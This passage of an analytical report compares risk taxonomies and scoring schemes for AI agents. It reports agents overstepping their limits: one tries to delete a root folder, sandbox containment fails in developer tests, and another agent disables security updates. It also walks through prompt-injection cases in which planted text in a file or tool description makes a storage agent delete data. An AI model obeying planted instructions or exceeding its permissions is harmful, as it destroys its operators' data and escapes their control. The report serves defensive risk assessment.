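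Published incidents are also a poor test of whether the four properties cause harm. If nine in ten agents run without anyone reading their logs, about nine in ten incidents will involve unread logs even if reading them makes no difference. To test for an effect, investigators would have to compare agents that caused harm with similar agents that didn't, and companies have little reason to write reports about the second group. The comparison of solved and unsolved ExploitGym tasks is valuable because it is the closest to such a test in the three cases.

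Companies can still largely decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia plans to change this. By November 2026, its government had accepted the recommendations of an urgent review of the Medicare case, which include mandatory, immediate reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a law. But the government's announcement doesn't define when a model counts as out of control, according to Infobae. Until the government defines this, one company might report every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox while another reports only successful break-ins, so their totals would not be comparable.

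## Other schemes that start from an agent's properties

IBM's four properties leave out much of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents, including the agents' goals and the sensitivity of the data they could access. Other researchers have based schemes on different properties of agents, and two of the best-known schemes include goals.

### Four signs of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to anticipate harms from agents before companies had released many of them. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, but don't set a threshold at which agency begins.

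Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions about the distant future.

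The storage agent has all four properties. The company tells it to spend less but not how, and it deletes folders without approval. It has a number to reduce, the monthly bill, and to move 100 folders it needs a plan in which each move depends on the earlier ones.

The definition of "underspecification" concerns the means to a goal, although the word suggests that the goal is vague. The concept is therefore close to IBM's open-endedness but somewhat broader, because even an agent with a single tool can decide when and how often to use it.

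Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They count many factory robots as autonomous without agency, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. They also borrow from economics the idea of a principal who delegates work to an agent with different incentives and information. Delegation doesn't remove the principal's responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring.

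The harms that concern them most are slow and widespread, such as the loss of collective decision-making and the concentration of power. IBM's properties are better suited to describing a single run that goes wrong. An engineer can check whether one deletion is reversible, but it is much harder to determine whether the effects of ten years of hiring decisions by many companies' agents are.

### Four graded scales

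Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science. All seven involve acting without outside direction, affecting an environment and pursuing goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based three of their four dimensions on these features, calling them autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. The fourth, generality, is the range of tasks and settings in which the agent works well. Not every definition includes it, but it matters in debates about general-purpose AI.

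Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale is an adaptation of the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task; a person directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks; a person stays ready to take over | One goal, with a longer sequence of actions | A family of closely related tasks |
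| 3 | Does most tasks; a person helps with critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight or control | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

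Efficacy combines two judgements: how much the agent can change (nothing, a little (constrained), a good deal (intermediate) or almost everything (comprehensive)) and whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. An agent that only observes scores 0. If we number the other three degrees of impact and the three environments from 1 to 3, in the order listed, every other score in the matrix is the sum of the two numbers minus one. A constrained agent in a physical environment therefore scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as an intermediate agent in a mediated one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a rough guide and accept that the weights may need adjusting.

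The storage agent has no obvious place in this matrix. In a mediated environment, an agent affects the outside world only through people, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a live folder does neither, and nor did the agent that wiped out PocketOS's database. An assessor who rated the storage agent's impact as intermediate could score it 3 by treating its environment as mediated, or 4 by treating it as physical. This is a serious gap because most of today's agents act directly on live digital systems.

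The four levels together form an agent's profile. The paper gives these examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, but it can affect only a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people do, even though it can't act online. Waymo's car handles a narrower range of tasks than either language model but has the highest autonomy and efficacy, partly because little of what it does on the road can be reversed. Both language models are now old, so the table illustrates the method better than it describes current products.

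The profiles help match controls to agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at autonomy level 1, while level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to intervene. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent did what its user wanted, and high generality means that rules for one industry may not be enough. They favour regular reassessment of each deployment because new tools, memory or a much larger number of users can change an agent's levels even when the underlying model stays the same.

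### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a single five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and the details of the call. At the fourth, it also decides which step comes next and when to stop, as the storage agent does. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

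They argue that risks to people rise with each level because people give up more control. They reached this conclusion by collecting statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and the news, and considering how autonomy affects values such as accuracy and safety. For example, a language model's false output may be only a wrong sentence at the lowest level, but at the third it can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool, and at the fourth one error can cause others. More autonomy can both serve and undermine some values. A more autonomous agent gives its user more help, but it may also replace somebody's job.

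Mitchell and colleagues worry most that a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. They therefore prefer agents that leave some control to people. The mechanisms are plausible, but a review of other people's statements can't show how steeply risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next.

The best reply is that autonomy is dangerous only when combined with the power to affect something. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer can do little harm, but one that only fills in payment orders can empty a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this exception, since they consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned with what people want and significantly limited.

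In practice, this exception is small. Few companies would pay for an agent that met all three conditions, and containment can fail, as it did in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. A developer who relies on a sandbox to justify full autonomy should have to show that the sandbox works.

The paper defines the fifth level, full autonomy, in two ways. In the table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, which includes an ordinary coding agent testing a script in a sandbox. Elsewhere, the paper limits the term to systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints". The second definition is easier to defend, but it makes the paper's argument depend on what the code can access as well as on who wrote it.

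### How these schemes compare with IBM's

The next table matches the main dimensions of each scheme. The matches are approximate.

| Question | IBM | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can people see? | Opacity | Not included | Not included | Not part of the levels |
| How freely does the agent choose its means? | Open-endedness | Underspecification | Part of autonomy | Main basis of the levels |
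| How many steps or parts depend on one another? | Complexity | Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity | Multi-step work from level four |
| Can anyone undo its actions? | Irreversibility | Not included | Part of efficacy | Not part of the levels |
| Does it act without a person? | Autonomy, separate from the four | Directness of impact | Autonomy | Main basis of the levels |
| What kind of goal does it pursue? | Not included | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Not part of the levels |
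| How wide is its range of tasks? | Not included | Not included | Generality | Not part of the levels |

Only IBM makes opacity and irreversibility separate properties. Both are useful to ask about, but they depend heavily on the agent's environment. For example, if the storage provider keeps deleted folders for 30 days, a deletion can be reversed during that time. If the company moves to a provider that erases them at once, the same agent with the same tools becomes riskier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat reversibility as a feature of the environment.

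Opacity likewise depends on who is looking. The provider can read its sales agent's trace, but the storage company sees only the messages that agent sends. The main exception is the language model's internal arithmetic, which is opaque to both.

A company always assesses an agent in some setting, as IBM could fairly answer, so a rating from one deployment may be wrong for another. A supplier could test an agent on files with backups and truthfully describe its actions as reversible, and a customer could then connect it to email. A company can often change the agent's surroundings without changing the model, for example by paying to keep backups longer or requiring a supplier to share its logs.

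A bigger weakness of IBM's scheme is that it leaves out goals. Suppose a company has two storage agents with the same model, tools, logs and backups. It tells one to cut the bill by 30% and the other to suggest savings and stop when it is unsure. Both would get much the same rating on IBM's properties. Adding goal-directedness would at least separate the agent with a numerical target from the one that is allowed to stop. This difference seems to have mattered at OpenAI, where agents in the same kind of sandbox mostly used their message board to discuss tasks that no model had solved.

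Goal complexity is less helpful here. By the paper's definition, a goal with constraints is more complex than one without them. If the company adds "without deleting anything the law requires us to keep", the agent's goal becomes more complex, but its work should become safer. The scale is a better measure of what an agent can handle than of whether its goal is good. None of these schemes rates the content of the goal, so an agent with a simple, harmful goal could score low on both goal complexity and generality.

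### Which properties developers worry about

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks they see in agents. Each interview lasted about an hour. All the developers had worked on agents for end users and had tried to address the risks. The largest groups worked on customer support and information technology, with seven developers each.

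| Property or requirement | Risk the developers described | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent breaks the rules it was given | 8 |
| Complex environment | Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Complex goals | Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Adaptability | Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Layers of models, tools and agents | Compounding errors | 7 |
| Layers of models, tools and agents | Compounding delays | 4 |
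| Security in use | Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Security in use | Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |
| Monitoring in use | Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Monitoring in use | Unclear responsibility | 8 |

Some of these worries came from experience. One developer recalled that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

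Opacity matters more in these interviews than in IBM's risk table, where the board never names it as a reason. Irreversibility comes up only in connection with solutions. Some developers designed agents whose actions people could undo, though two pointed out that not every action can be undone.

The counts show how many developers discussed a risk, so the 27 who didn't mention rule-breaking may still consider it serious. The study also isn't an independent test of IBM's scheme, because everyone interviewed worked at IBM and a questionnaire before the interviews used risks from the company's own AI Risk Atlas. The most informative results may therefore be those about the three risks that the Atlas doesn't fully cover, which are rule-breaking, compounding errors and compounding delays.

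Developers often reduced a risk by restricting the property behind it. Fifteen developers limited their agents' adaptability, for instance by replacing free planning with a fixed workflow. Eight restricted the tools and systems around the agent, seven its autonomy and five its goals. Property-based schemes therefore have a practical advantage, because identifying the property behind a risk also helps developers find a control. But 12 developers said that controls could make the agent perform worse, and 17 worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they too relied on language models.

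### From properties to tiers in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies on how to deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated to version 1.5 in May) treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact and lists factors that affect each.

The factors for impact are how much error the job can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions. The factors for likelihood are autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, reliance on another company's agent, and the complexity of the whole system. Version 1.5 added the last two likelihood factors.

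This list covers IBM's four properties fairly well and adds the sensitivity of data, which mattered in the Medicare case. IMDA includes limited visibility under reliance on another company's agent, which it treats as a factor in likelihood. But limited visibility can also increase the impact, because a hidden error runs for longer.

IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, but it describes how one company did so. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. The company scored each type of request on how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and on whether a person could realistically review the work.

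| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live software, security or permissions | Nothing |

The tiers are easy to understand and focus engineers' time on the actions where mistakes would do the most harm. But Dayos classes every Tier 1 action as reversible, which is doubtful for password resets and access requests. If the agent gives an impostor access to an employee's account, an engineer can revoke the access later but can't undo the disclosure of anything the impostor has read. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the user is the impostor. Dayos also audits a sample of Tier 1 actions biweekly, so a mistake outside the sample may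 go unnoticed. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, a mistake in the sample is audited a week later on average.

The case study reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates for the three tiers.

IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The framework starts from what an agent can do, such as running code or sending messages, and links those capabilities to risks and controls. For the storage agent, an assessor would consider the risks of deleting files separately from those of sending email, and could drop the email risks if the company removed its email tools. TrustX also uses the abbreviation ARC, but for a different set of tiers, published in July 2026.

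### A numerical score for the storage agent

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) gives each security flaw a score from 0 to 10. It starts with the flaw's score under CVSS, a common system for rating software flaws, and adds to it according to the agent's properties. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

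An assessor rates ten factors as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). They are autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, variable behaviour, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. With *F* as the sum of these ratings, the formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F/10) × T] × M

*T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

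Suppose an administrator plants an instruction in a file and the storage agent deletes the payroll folder. In its water treatment plant example, OWASP gives a CVSS score of 6.9 to an attack that comes from the local network, requires high privileges, and damages data and services without stealing anything. The planted instruction also fits that description. The agent might be rated as follows.

| Rating | Factors |
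|---|---|
| 1 | Acts without approval; has powerful tools; follows natural language; behaves variably with weak safeguards |
| 0.5 | Uses a few signals from its surroundings; leaves partial records; remembers within a session; consults one other agent |
| 0 | Has a fixed identity; can't modify itself |

The sum is 6. With *T* at 0.97 and no safeguards, the agent's properties add 1.8 (3.1 × 0.6 × 0.97), which brings the total to 8.7. OWASP rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "High".

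Opacity is one of the ten factors, but reversibility isn't, so *F* stays at 6 if the provider introduces a 30-day recycle bin. An assessor could account for the recycle bin by lowering the CVSS score or by counting it as a safeguard. A partial safeguard would bring the total down to 7.2, and a strong one to 5.8. The choice of *M* can therefore change this score by 2.9 points, almost as much as changing all ten factors from absent to full.

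The formula also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. For this agent, with no safeguards, it simplifies to 5.82 + 0.418 × CVSS, so any flaw with a CVSS score of 2.8 or more is at least "High", although CVSS itself rates 2.8 as "Low". In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores cover all four bands, from "Low" to "Critical", but seven of the final scores are "Critical" and the other three are "High". A security team with time to fix only three of the ten flaws would get less help from the final bands than from the original ones.

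Opacity receives the full rating in all ten examples, so it doesn't distinguish them. Its meaning also varies between examples. It refers to decisions that nobody can trace in one, a fake video call in another, and a malicious software library that looks genuine in a third. Only the first clearly fits the factor's definition.

### Whether the ratings can be added

The ratings 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. A partial rating (0.5) is worse than 0 and better than 1, but not necessarily halfway between them.

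The value given to a partial rating can change which agent looks riskier. Suppose one agent has two full ratings and another has five partial ones, with zeros for everything else. If a full rating counts as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, the second agent scores higher, by 2.5 to 2. If a partial rating counted as 0.3 instead, which keeps the levels in the same order, the second agent would score only 1.5 and the first would look riskier. OWASP warns users not to average the final scores of different flaws because the scores are ordinal, yet its formula adds ten ordinal ratings to produce each score. The efficacy matrix by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rests on a similar assumption, since it counts one step up in impact as much as one step up in environment.

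The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended simple sums in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showing that adding up factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts' overall judgements do. An imperfect sum could likewise help a company that would otherwise rely on instinct. But Dawes based his finding on comparisons between predictions and actual outcomes.

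Tiers can be assigned without adding up scores. For example, a company can forbid the agent from taking any action that is both severe and permanent, however well it scores on everything else. This rule uses only the order of the ratings, so the result is the same whether "partial" means 0.3 or 0.5. It also prevents good logs from offsetting a missing backup.

No one seems to have published a comparison of any of these schemes' scores or tiers with the incidents that followed. OWASP calls its value for strong safeguards "provisional" and plans to adjust it once companies report how well their safeguards work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that their dimensions still need consistent measurement. This work may be slow because developers find risks hard to assess. Ten of the 35 whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had trouble assessing them at all, for example because they had too few realistic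 cases or no agreed right answer.

With enough records, researchers could check whether high-scoring agents cause more serious incidents. Suppose low-scoring agents cause one serious incident per 10,000 jobs and high-scoring agents cause two. Researchers would need about 250,000 jobs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that incidents are independent. Large companies have that many jobs. For example, IBM's personnel assistant alone handles far more in a year.

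The researchers would also have to account for the controls that the scores trigger. At Dayos, an engineer approves every fix in Tier 2 but not in Tier 1, so Tier 2 might have fewer incidents even if its requests are riskier. A simple count of incidents would then make the tiers look wrong, even though the engineers had prevented the harm. To separate the two effects, Dayos could record what the agent proposed before an engineer corrected it and compare error rates across tiers.

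## Schemes that start from failures, attacks or published lists

An engineer who rates an agent's properties needs to know the agent and its setting. Other taxonomies start from material such as researchers' existing lists of risks, failures that testers have provoked, or a diagram of where an attacker could get in.

### Combining published lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest attempt to combine existing lists. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases under rules set in advance. They also asked the authors whose documents they found to suggest others, and checked which works those documents cited and which works cited them. This produced 43 documents. They copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number, and classified it as its source presented it.

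To sort the risks, they chose the existing classification that best suited the material and tried to place every risk in it. When some didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They found that the lists mixed broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, with narrower hazards, such as noisy training data. One set of categories couldn't hold both, so they built two taxonomies.

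The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these three factors also has an "other" option, which makes 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

The repository held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks by March 2026, according to Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) in *The AI risk repository*. A year earlier it had 1,612 risks from 65. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories, but the total rose by only 113, so it may not count the same things each time. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that equivalent risks from different lists remain separate entries,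 so the total is also not a count of distinct risks.

A combined list reflects what people have chosen to write about. In the 2025 edition, multi-agent risks made up 3% of the entries and appeared in 5% of the documents. That suggests a gap in attention, since many of the documents predate the wide use of agents, but it doesn't show that such risks are rare. On the question of intent, 31% of entries are labelled "other", usually because the original authors didn't specify whether they meant an accident or an attack.

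### Attacking agents to see how they fail

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (Microsoft, 2025) traces the taxonomy to a 2019 list of AI failures and a matrix of attacks that Microsoft compiled in 2020 with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others. That matrix later became MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

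Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and trace the effects. Microsoft's team applied the method to existing agents and to ones they expected companies to build, and relied heavily on interviews and on imagining attacks.

They then classified each failure as either a security failure, which compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a safety failure, which harms users or society. They also separated failures that are new with agents from existing ones that agents make worse, much like IBM's labels "new" and "amplified".

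| | New with agents | Existing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | An attacker takes over or impersonates an agent | Prompt injection through outside content; poisoned memory |
| Safety | An organisation loses knowledge by relying on agents | Misinterpreted instructions; hallucination |

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) presents version 2.0 of the taxonomy, published in June after a year of tests on deployed agents. The new version adds seven failure modes.

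| Added failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside plugin, template or tool carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a role or permission, and the coordinator doesn't check it |
| Visual attack | Hidden text or a doctored image misleads an agent that operates a screen |
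| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a job biases later steps |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits tool descriptions or the trust between servers |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules |

Some additions follow changes in the technology. For example, researchers published 99 security flaws in MCP-related software in 2025, after much of the work on the first version was done. Other additions came from the tests. Red teamers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the agent worked, often just by asking it.

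In *STAC*'s tests of harmful tool sequences, attackers who didn't know an agent's tools and data did substantially worse. An agent that lists its tools for anyone who asks loses part of that protection.

The tests make the revision more credible than a list of imagined failures, but Microsoft doesn't state how many systems the team tested or how often each attack worked. Bypassed approvals occurred at "very high frequency", which could mean in most attempts or in most systems. Red teamers also choose what to try, and probably return to methods that have worked before. Microsoft also says the year's findings disproved some of the original predictions, but doesn't say which.

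The seven additions also overlap. Suppose the storage agent installs a file converter from a public MCP server, and the tool's description contains a planted instruction to delete originals after conversion. This is a supply chain compromise because the tool came from outside, MCP abuse because the attacker used a tool description, and goal hijacking because the agent now pursues the attacker's aim. All three categories are useful to a tester who wants to try every route, but someone counting incidents has to choose one of them.

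### Modelling the attacker's options

Engineers use threat modelling to look for attacks before anyone tries them. They draw a diagram of the system, mark every trust boundary, ask what an attacker could do at each one, and rank the possible attacks by likelihood and damage. For the storage agent, a supplier's file crosses a trust boundary when the agent reads it. The engineers would ask what happens if the file contains instructions, which tools the agent could use to follow them, and what would stop it.

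OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025, condenses this kind of analysis into a short list for development teams. The ten entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

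The list has ten entries because it follows a format OWASP has used for other kinds of software for two decades. To add an important new threat, OWASP therefore has to merge two entries or drop one. The entries also differ in kind. Poisoned memory is a way to attack an agent, whereas a cascading failure is a way for damage to spread, and it can follow an attack or a mistake. Neither point matters much to a team using the list for its main purpose, which is finding gaps in defences.

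The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS as starting points for threat modelling. The six agencies also have their own scheme, with five categories of risk, in the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May.

| Category | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
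| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Agents repeatedly replan and hand over tasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Scattered logs make it hard to tell which of several agents caused a wrong payment |

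The agencies don't explain how they arrived at these five categories, and their examples can fit more than one. The procurement case fits four. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only once, which is a configuration fault. Other agents trusted its output without checking, which is a structural fault. The logs looked legitimate because the attacker acted under the agent's identity, which is an accountability problem.

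The agencies arrange their advice by stage, from design to operation, so a reader worried about privilege has to collect the relevant measures from several chapters. The advice also covers irreversibility, which isn't one of the five categories. The agencies tell developers to make it possible to reverse an agent's actions and to return the agent to an earlier, safe version. Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

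### What makes a taxonomy good

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann set out a widely used method in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013). The builder first decides what the taxonomy is for, since that determines which features matter. In each round, the builder then either groups real cases or derives categories from theory.

Each dimension of the resulting scheme should answer one question, and every case should fit exactly one of its categories. For example, "Who owns the other agent?" could be a dimension with the answers "us", "a known partner" and "somebody unknown". Privilege, behaviour and accountability should not be categories of a single dimension, because a case may involve all three.

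The builder also needs to decide in advance when to stop. The paper's stopping conditions include that the last round added, merged or split nothing and that every category contains at least one real case. The finished taxonomy should be concise, able to tell cases apart, complete, easy to extend, and useful for explaining the cases it covers.

The MIT causal taxonomy comes closest to this form. It has three dimensions, and each is exhaustive because it includes an "other" option. Microsoft's two divisions are also dimensions, but the failure modes within them overlap, as do the entries in the lists from OWASP and the six agencies.

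Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the auditing company Eticas, have the clearest rule for how finely to divide categories. They split a category if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and merge two categories if auditors would always test them together. This gives them 70 active subcategories in ten groups. The number will change because it depends on the tests auditors have, but readers can at least see how it was reached.

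A taxonomy also has to give different people the same answer. Suppose two employees each label 100 incidents as deliberate or accidental, and they agree on 90. This sounds good, but if each of them calls 90 incidents accidental, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

They have achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance. The raters must also work independently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) rated how far 45 sets of tests and related resources covered ten kinds of risk. The first author made all 450 ratings, then three language models reviewed them and proposed no change to 99.1%. Li, Fung and colleagues rightly warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models saw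 the existing ratings before giving their own.

Finally, a category should help someone choose a safeguard. Checking a tool's digital signature can protect against an instruction planted in the tool's description but not against one planted in a supplier's file, so a company has reason to separate these cases even though both are prompt injection. If two categories always call for the same safeguard, the company can merge them without affecting its choice.

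### One incident in several schemes

Suppose the company and a supplier share a folder of technical drawings. After a dispute, someone at the supplier adds a text file with a note that the folder is obsolete and an instruction for any AI agent to delete it. The storage agent, which is looking for files to clear, reads the text and deletes the folder with its ordinary delete tool. Nobody has to approve the deletion, and the provider keeps no copy.

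| Scheme | Where the case fits | Reason for doubt or overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, causes | After deployment; human or AI; intentional or unintentional | A person planned the deletion, but an agent carried it out |
| MIT, domains | Security vulnerabilities and attacks; perhaps lack of robustness | The attack exploits the agent's unreliability, and no subdomain is specifically about destroyed data |
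| Microsoft | Prompt injection; goal hijacking | One describes the way in, the other the change in the agent |
| OWASP | Goal hijacking; tool misuse; perhaps abuse of privilege | The agent's aim changed, and it then misused a permitted tool |
| Six agencies | Behaviour; design; perhaps privilege | The agent obeyed an attacker, and the company had required no approval |
| Li and colleagues | Prompt injection | They classify by root cause |
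| Four properties | Open-endedness; irreversibility | No property describes the attack itself |

The doubts about privilege depend on whether the supplier's employee could have deleted the folder directly. If he could, the agent gave him no new power. If he had permission only to add files, he used the agent's authority to do something he couldn't do himself.

The schemes overlap mostly because they label different stages from risk source to impact. Here the missing approval is the source, the planted text is the trigger, the agent's changed aim is an intermediate step, and the deletion is the event. Li and colleagues get a single answer because they have a rule for choosing which stage to label. The drawback is that they would put this deletion in the same category as a leaked password if both began with a planted instruction.

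Of the four properties, complexity and opacity hardly help to describe the case. Complexity plays little part because one agent made one decision. Opacity would matter only if nobody noticed the deletion or nobody could find the planted file afterwards, and here the deletion is permanent as soon as it happens.

Changing one fact at a time shows more clearly how the schemes differ. If the text had been an honest note about a different folder and the agent had misread it, the MIT causes would become "AI" and "unintentional", Microsoft's category would become "misinterpreted instructions", and OWASP's goal hijacking would no longer apply. The four properties would stay the same. With the original attack, if the provider had kept a copy for 30 days, irreversibility would no longer apply, but the other classifications would stay the same.

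The four properties therefore can't distinguish an attack from an accident, which a company needs to do when it decides whom to investigate. When it decides what to back up, it needs to distinguish a permanent loss from a brief disruption, and the other schemes can't do that.

### How well existing frameworks cover agents

Companies that deploy agents usually have to follow laws and standards written for different systems. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with 18 of these frameworks in July 2026. For each framework, they recorded whether any subcategory in each of eight main categories had a close match, only a weaker one, or none.

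| Eticas category | Close match | Weaker match | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The paper calls the result for agents a structural gap. Regulators take years to agree on a text, but companies adopted agents within about 18 months. The EU AI Act has only a weaker match, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has none. An auditor who checked the storage agent against only these two would need another framework to cover risks such as a chain of harmful tool calls.

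This conclusion is probably right about vocabulary, but the figure of 11 frameworks without a match exaggerates the gap. Four of the 11 are IEEE standards on transparency, privacy or bias, and a fifth is a vocabulary for data privacy, so nobody would expect them to cover agents. The MIT repository is also marked as having no match, although one of its subdomains covers multi-agent risks, including cascading failures. Eticas has a group of subcategories on the same subject. The paper describes environmental impact as the category on which frameworks converge most cleanly, yet that category has fewer close matches than agentic AI.

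According to the paper's text, only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly, but its table gives a close match to AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from government rules and company policies. Eticas's own auditors made all the matches by hand and call them tentative. The company also sells audits, so it benefits if customers believe that existing frameworks aren't enough.

A law can also apply to agents without mentioning them. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and an agent that screens job applicants has to meet those requirements like any other screening program. The Act doesn't describe how an auditor should test whether an agent meets them.

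Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most taxonomies stop at this point, and they go on to grade one named risk, that a model discloses personal data somebody gave it earlier. Using published results for GPT-4-0314, an old model, they report disclosure in 0% of trials when the model was given no example of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Their scale converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity sets the grade, an E. Averaging the rates to 45% would have hidden that the model disclosed nothing without an example and that disclosure rose sharply after just one.

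The same procedure would suit the storage agent. A tester could plant instructions of increasing subtlety in 100 folders and record how many folders the agent deletes. But the paper's validated examples concern privacy and fairness, not agents. Eticas publishes only 32 of its 70 subcategories and withholds most of its severity thresholds, so outsiders can reuse the subcategory names more easily than the severity grades.

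### Whether agent safety tests agree

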